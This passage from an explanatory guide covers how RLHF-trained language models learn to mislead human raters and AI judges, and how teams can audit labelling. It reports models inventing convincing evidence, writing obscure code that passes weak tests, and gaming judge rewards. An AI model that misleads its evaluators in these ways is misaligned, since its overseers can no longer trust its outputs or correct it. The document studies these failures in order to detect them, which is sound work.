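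Invented citations fit this pattern well. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the sources to tell whether an answer is well sourced or only looks it, and that preference labelling omits this expensive step. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

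In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of RLHF on human raters. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Raters judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced them.

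Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to the questions and had three minutes per answer. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The freelancers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the students were also paid more for correct judgements.

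The researchers trained the question model with two rewards, one based on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the other on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programs, the reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests in the data set. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

The table shows how often raters approved wrong answers on problems that both versions of the model got wrong. The last two columns apply the majority-vote formula to those rates, assuming independent raters and equally convincing wrong answers.

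| Task and reward | One rater, before | One rater, after | Vote of five, before | Vote of five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 33% | 77% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 44% | 84% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 16% | 46% |

Before training, a vote of five raters would have removed some false approvals on questions and halved them on programs. After training, the same vote would have added many false approvals on questions and made almost no difference on programs.

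Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

The raters tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes per question with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). But the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, all of which a wrong program could pass. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models misled raters far less often, which suggests the flawed rewards were the cause.

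The study varied neither the raters' time nor their skill, so it does not show whether more time or more skilled raters would have helped. The time limit for questions was tight. A typical passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, takes about 15 minutes to read, and raters misjudged more than 40% of answers even before training. But the judgements behind the task-specific reward came from people with no time limit, and false approvals rose just as much as with the general reward. The two sets of judgements also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the time limit.

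### Newer results

No direct replication with human raters seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several experiments have found a similar pattern using automatic scores or AI judges.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic-style problems with a larger model as judge. Accuracy stayed flat when the rewards came from the judge but rose by 5.4 percentage points when they came from the true answers. In one case the judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

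The decline can begin early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal tasks fell from 50% to 33% accuracy between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward rose. A team that checked only at the end of training would have missed the whole decline. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the collapse came late, and giving the evaluator true answers for 1% of prompts prevented it. That is encouraging for teams with few reference labels, although those prompts had checkable answers and most preference pairs do not.

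The reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is a poor way to detect labeling errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 10% of the labels in a preference collection at random, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When half the labels were reversed, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random, but the reward model's score for the chosen answer still rose with the number of candidates.

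### Raters who adapt, tire or consult a chatbot

Raters also learn what a team checks, and some adjust their work to pass. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes instructions for people who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. Reviewers must not tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, because raters who know the signs can hide them more easily. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

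Written reasons are not a reliable check on raters' choices. Wu had 50 people compare answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and their explanations for the swapped answers were as long as those for their real choices.

A better model may also make raters less alert, because flaws become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which presents no new data, argues that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. A rater who spends five minutes per pair sees a flaw about every 50 minutes when 10% of pairs are flawed, but about every four hours when 2% are. Tiredness makes this worse, as the section on rater time explained. Planting flaws may help by making them less rare.

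Raters who consult the same chatbot may not give independent opinions. If three of five raters copy its answer, that answer wins the vote. How often this happens depends on where the team recruits raters.

The most direct measurement of AI use in online studies comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their work on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT on at least one study, only 1% of their 712,930 submissions involved it, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. About half of the AI-assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not screen. Researchers nearly always paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when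 the instructions had banned AI.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found higher rates in a summer 2025 survey with written answers. Based on copying and pasting and on what people admitted, they suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot. If each of five raters copied the same chatbot at those rates, copied picks would form a majority on 0.5% of pairs at the Prolific rate and 97% at the Mechanical Turk rate. Neither study covered preference labelling, so a team needs to measure how often its own raters use chatbots. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that people there use AI "all the time".

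Two common signs of chatbot use, unusual speed and low agreement between raters, can mislead. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers online, and 28 of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use named unusual speed as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected were no faster than the others. Low agreement is no better as a sign, because copying from chatbots can raise agreement. In *TaP* (2025), AI models agreed with one another on more than 90% of preference pairs, while people agreed on nearly 80%. It doesn't fully help if raters use different chatbots, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so as models become more capable.

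Teams sometimes create the same problem by showing raters an AI model's suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 people who labelled themes in conversations. People who saw suggestions adopted many of them and became more confident, but they did not work faster. The AI models then appeared more accurate when measured against the resulting labels. Auditors should therefore not see an AI model's choice before they make their own.

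Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test for copying that works even when a label is a single click. The team asks a chatbot to label the pairs, then groups them by its answer. Within each group, the team compares how often two raters agree on the same pair with how often their picks match across two different pairs. The difference is the rater's score.

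Suppose the chatbot picks A on a group of pairs, A is better in 80% of them, and honest raters are independently right 85% of the time. Two honest raters agree on the same pair 74.5% of the time, and their picks match across different pairs 58.8% of the time. Their score is the difference, about 16 points. A rater who copies the chatbot always picks A, which matches an honest rater's pick 71% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, so the copier scores 0.

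The researchers added simulated cheats to 10,461 real preference questions. When some of the cheats copied GPT-4, an honest rater had an 85% chance of scoring above a cheat on the test, compared with 68% under the Dawid-Skene model. The test works less well if the team's chatbot differs from the one the raters use. Like other rankings based on agreement, it can also give a low score to the one rater who looks up sources.

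### A schedule of checks

A team should repeat its checks whenever raters start judging answers from a new version of the model, because an audit of the old version's answers gives little information about new flaws. The costs below use the prices from earlier sections and exclude the work of planting flaws.

| Check | Size | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh audit | 100 random pairs from the new version, with a 15-minute expert review of each | $3,125 |
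| Old and new wrong answers | 65 from each version, mixed together, one general label each | $271 |
| Hidden flaws by time and skill | 60 new planted flaws, with general raters and experts at 5 and 15 minutes | $3,000 |
| Correlation between raters | The 100 audited pairs, with five general labels each | $1,042 |

For two versions this comes to about $15,000, part of which can be covered by the money already budgeted for random reviews. The team also has to save some of its labelling budget for the second version. It can measure accuracy on prompts with known answers several times during training, starting early, at little cost beyond computing.

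The second check copies the design of Wen and colleagues. With 65 wrong answers from each version of the model, a team has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals as large as the one Wen and colleagues found on question answering. A rise only on the new version's answers means the model has changed, but if raters approve more wrong answers from both versions than they used to, the change is in the raters.

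The team should track errors on hidden flaws from one version to the next, separately from the overall error rate, because the overall rate can improve while those errors rise, as with majority votes. It should also track false alarms, since otherwise it could mistake stricter raters for more perceptive ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors but also objected to 10% of correct assessments.

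Using new test items matters as much as testing regularly, because raters can learn a fixed set of test pairs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned an AI judge on ten cases, and it similarly came to fit those cases instead of human judgement in general.

If the correlation between raters rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the effective number of raters in a panel of five falls from 3.6 to 1.7.

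### When to move the money

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More errors on ordinary pairs, with low correlation | Random mistakes | Buy more labels, usually on new pairs |
| General raters find flaws in 15 minutes that they miss in 5 | Too little searching | Buy more time |
| Experts find flaws that general raters miss even in 15 minutes | Missing knowledge | Buy more skill for those subjects |
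| Experts miss the flaws too | No one looks for them, or no one can see them | Try other tools or experts with different training |
| Correlation and agreement with a chatbot both rise | Copying | Find the raters responsible before buying more labels |
| Fresh audits find few hidden flaws | The model or the labels have improved | Move some money back to quick labels |

A few people may do most of the copying, so it should be dealt with rater by rater. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, leaving out the 21 heaviest users would have cut the share of affected submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A clear request may also help. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none of using it, down from 8%, although the drop could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well, since 29% of participants then gave useless answers.

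A small change in the share of planted flaws that raters find doesn't justify moving money, because it could be due to chance. With 60 planted flaws per version, the share has to change by about 18 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If a smaller change occurs in the same direction in two consecutive versions, the team can test more flaws of that kind before hiring anyone.
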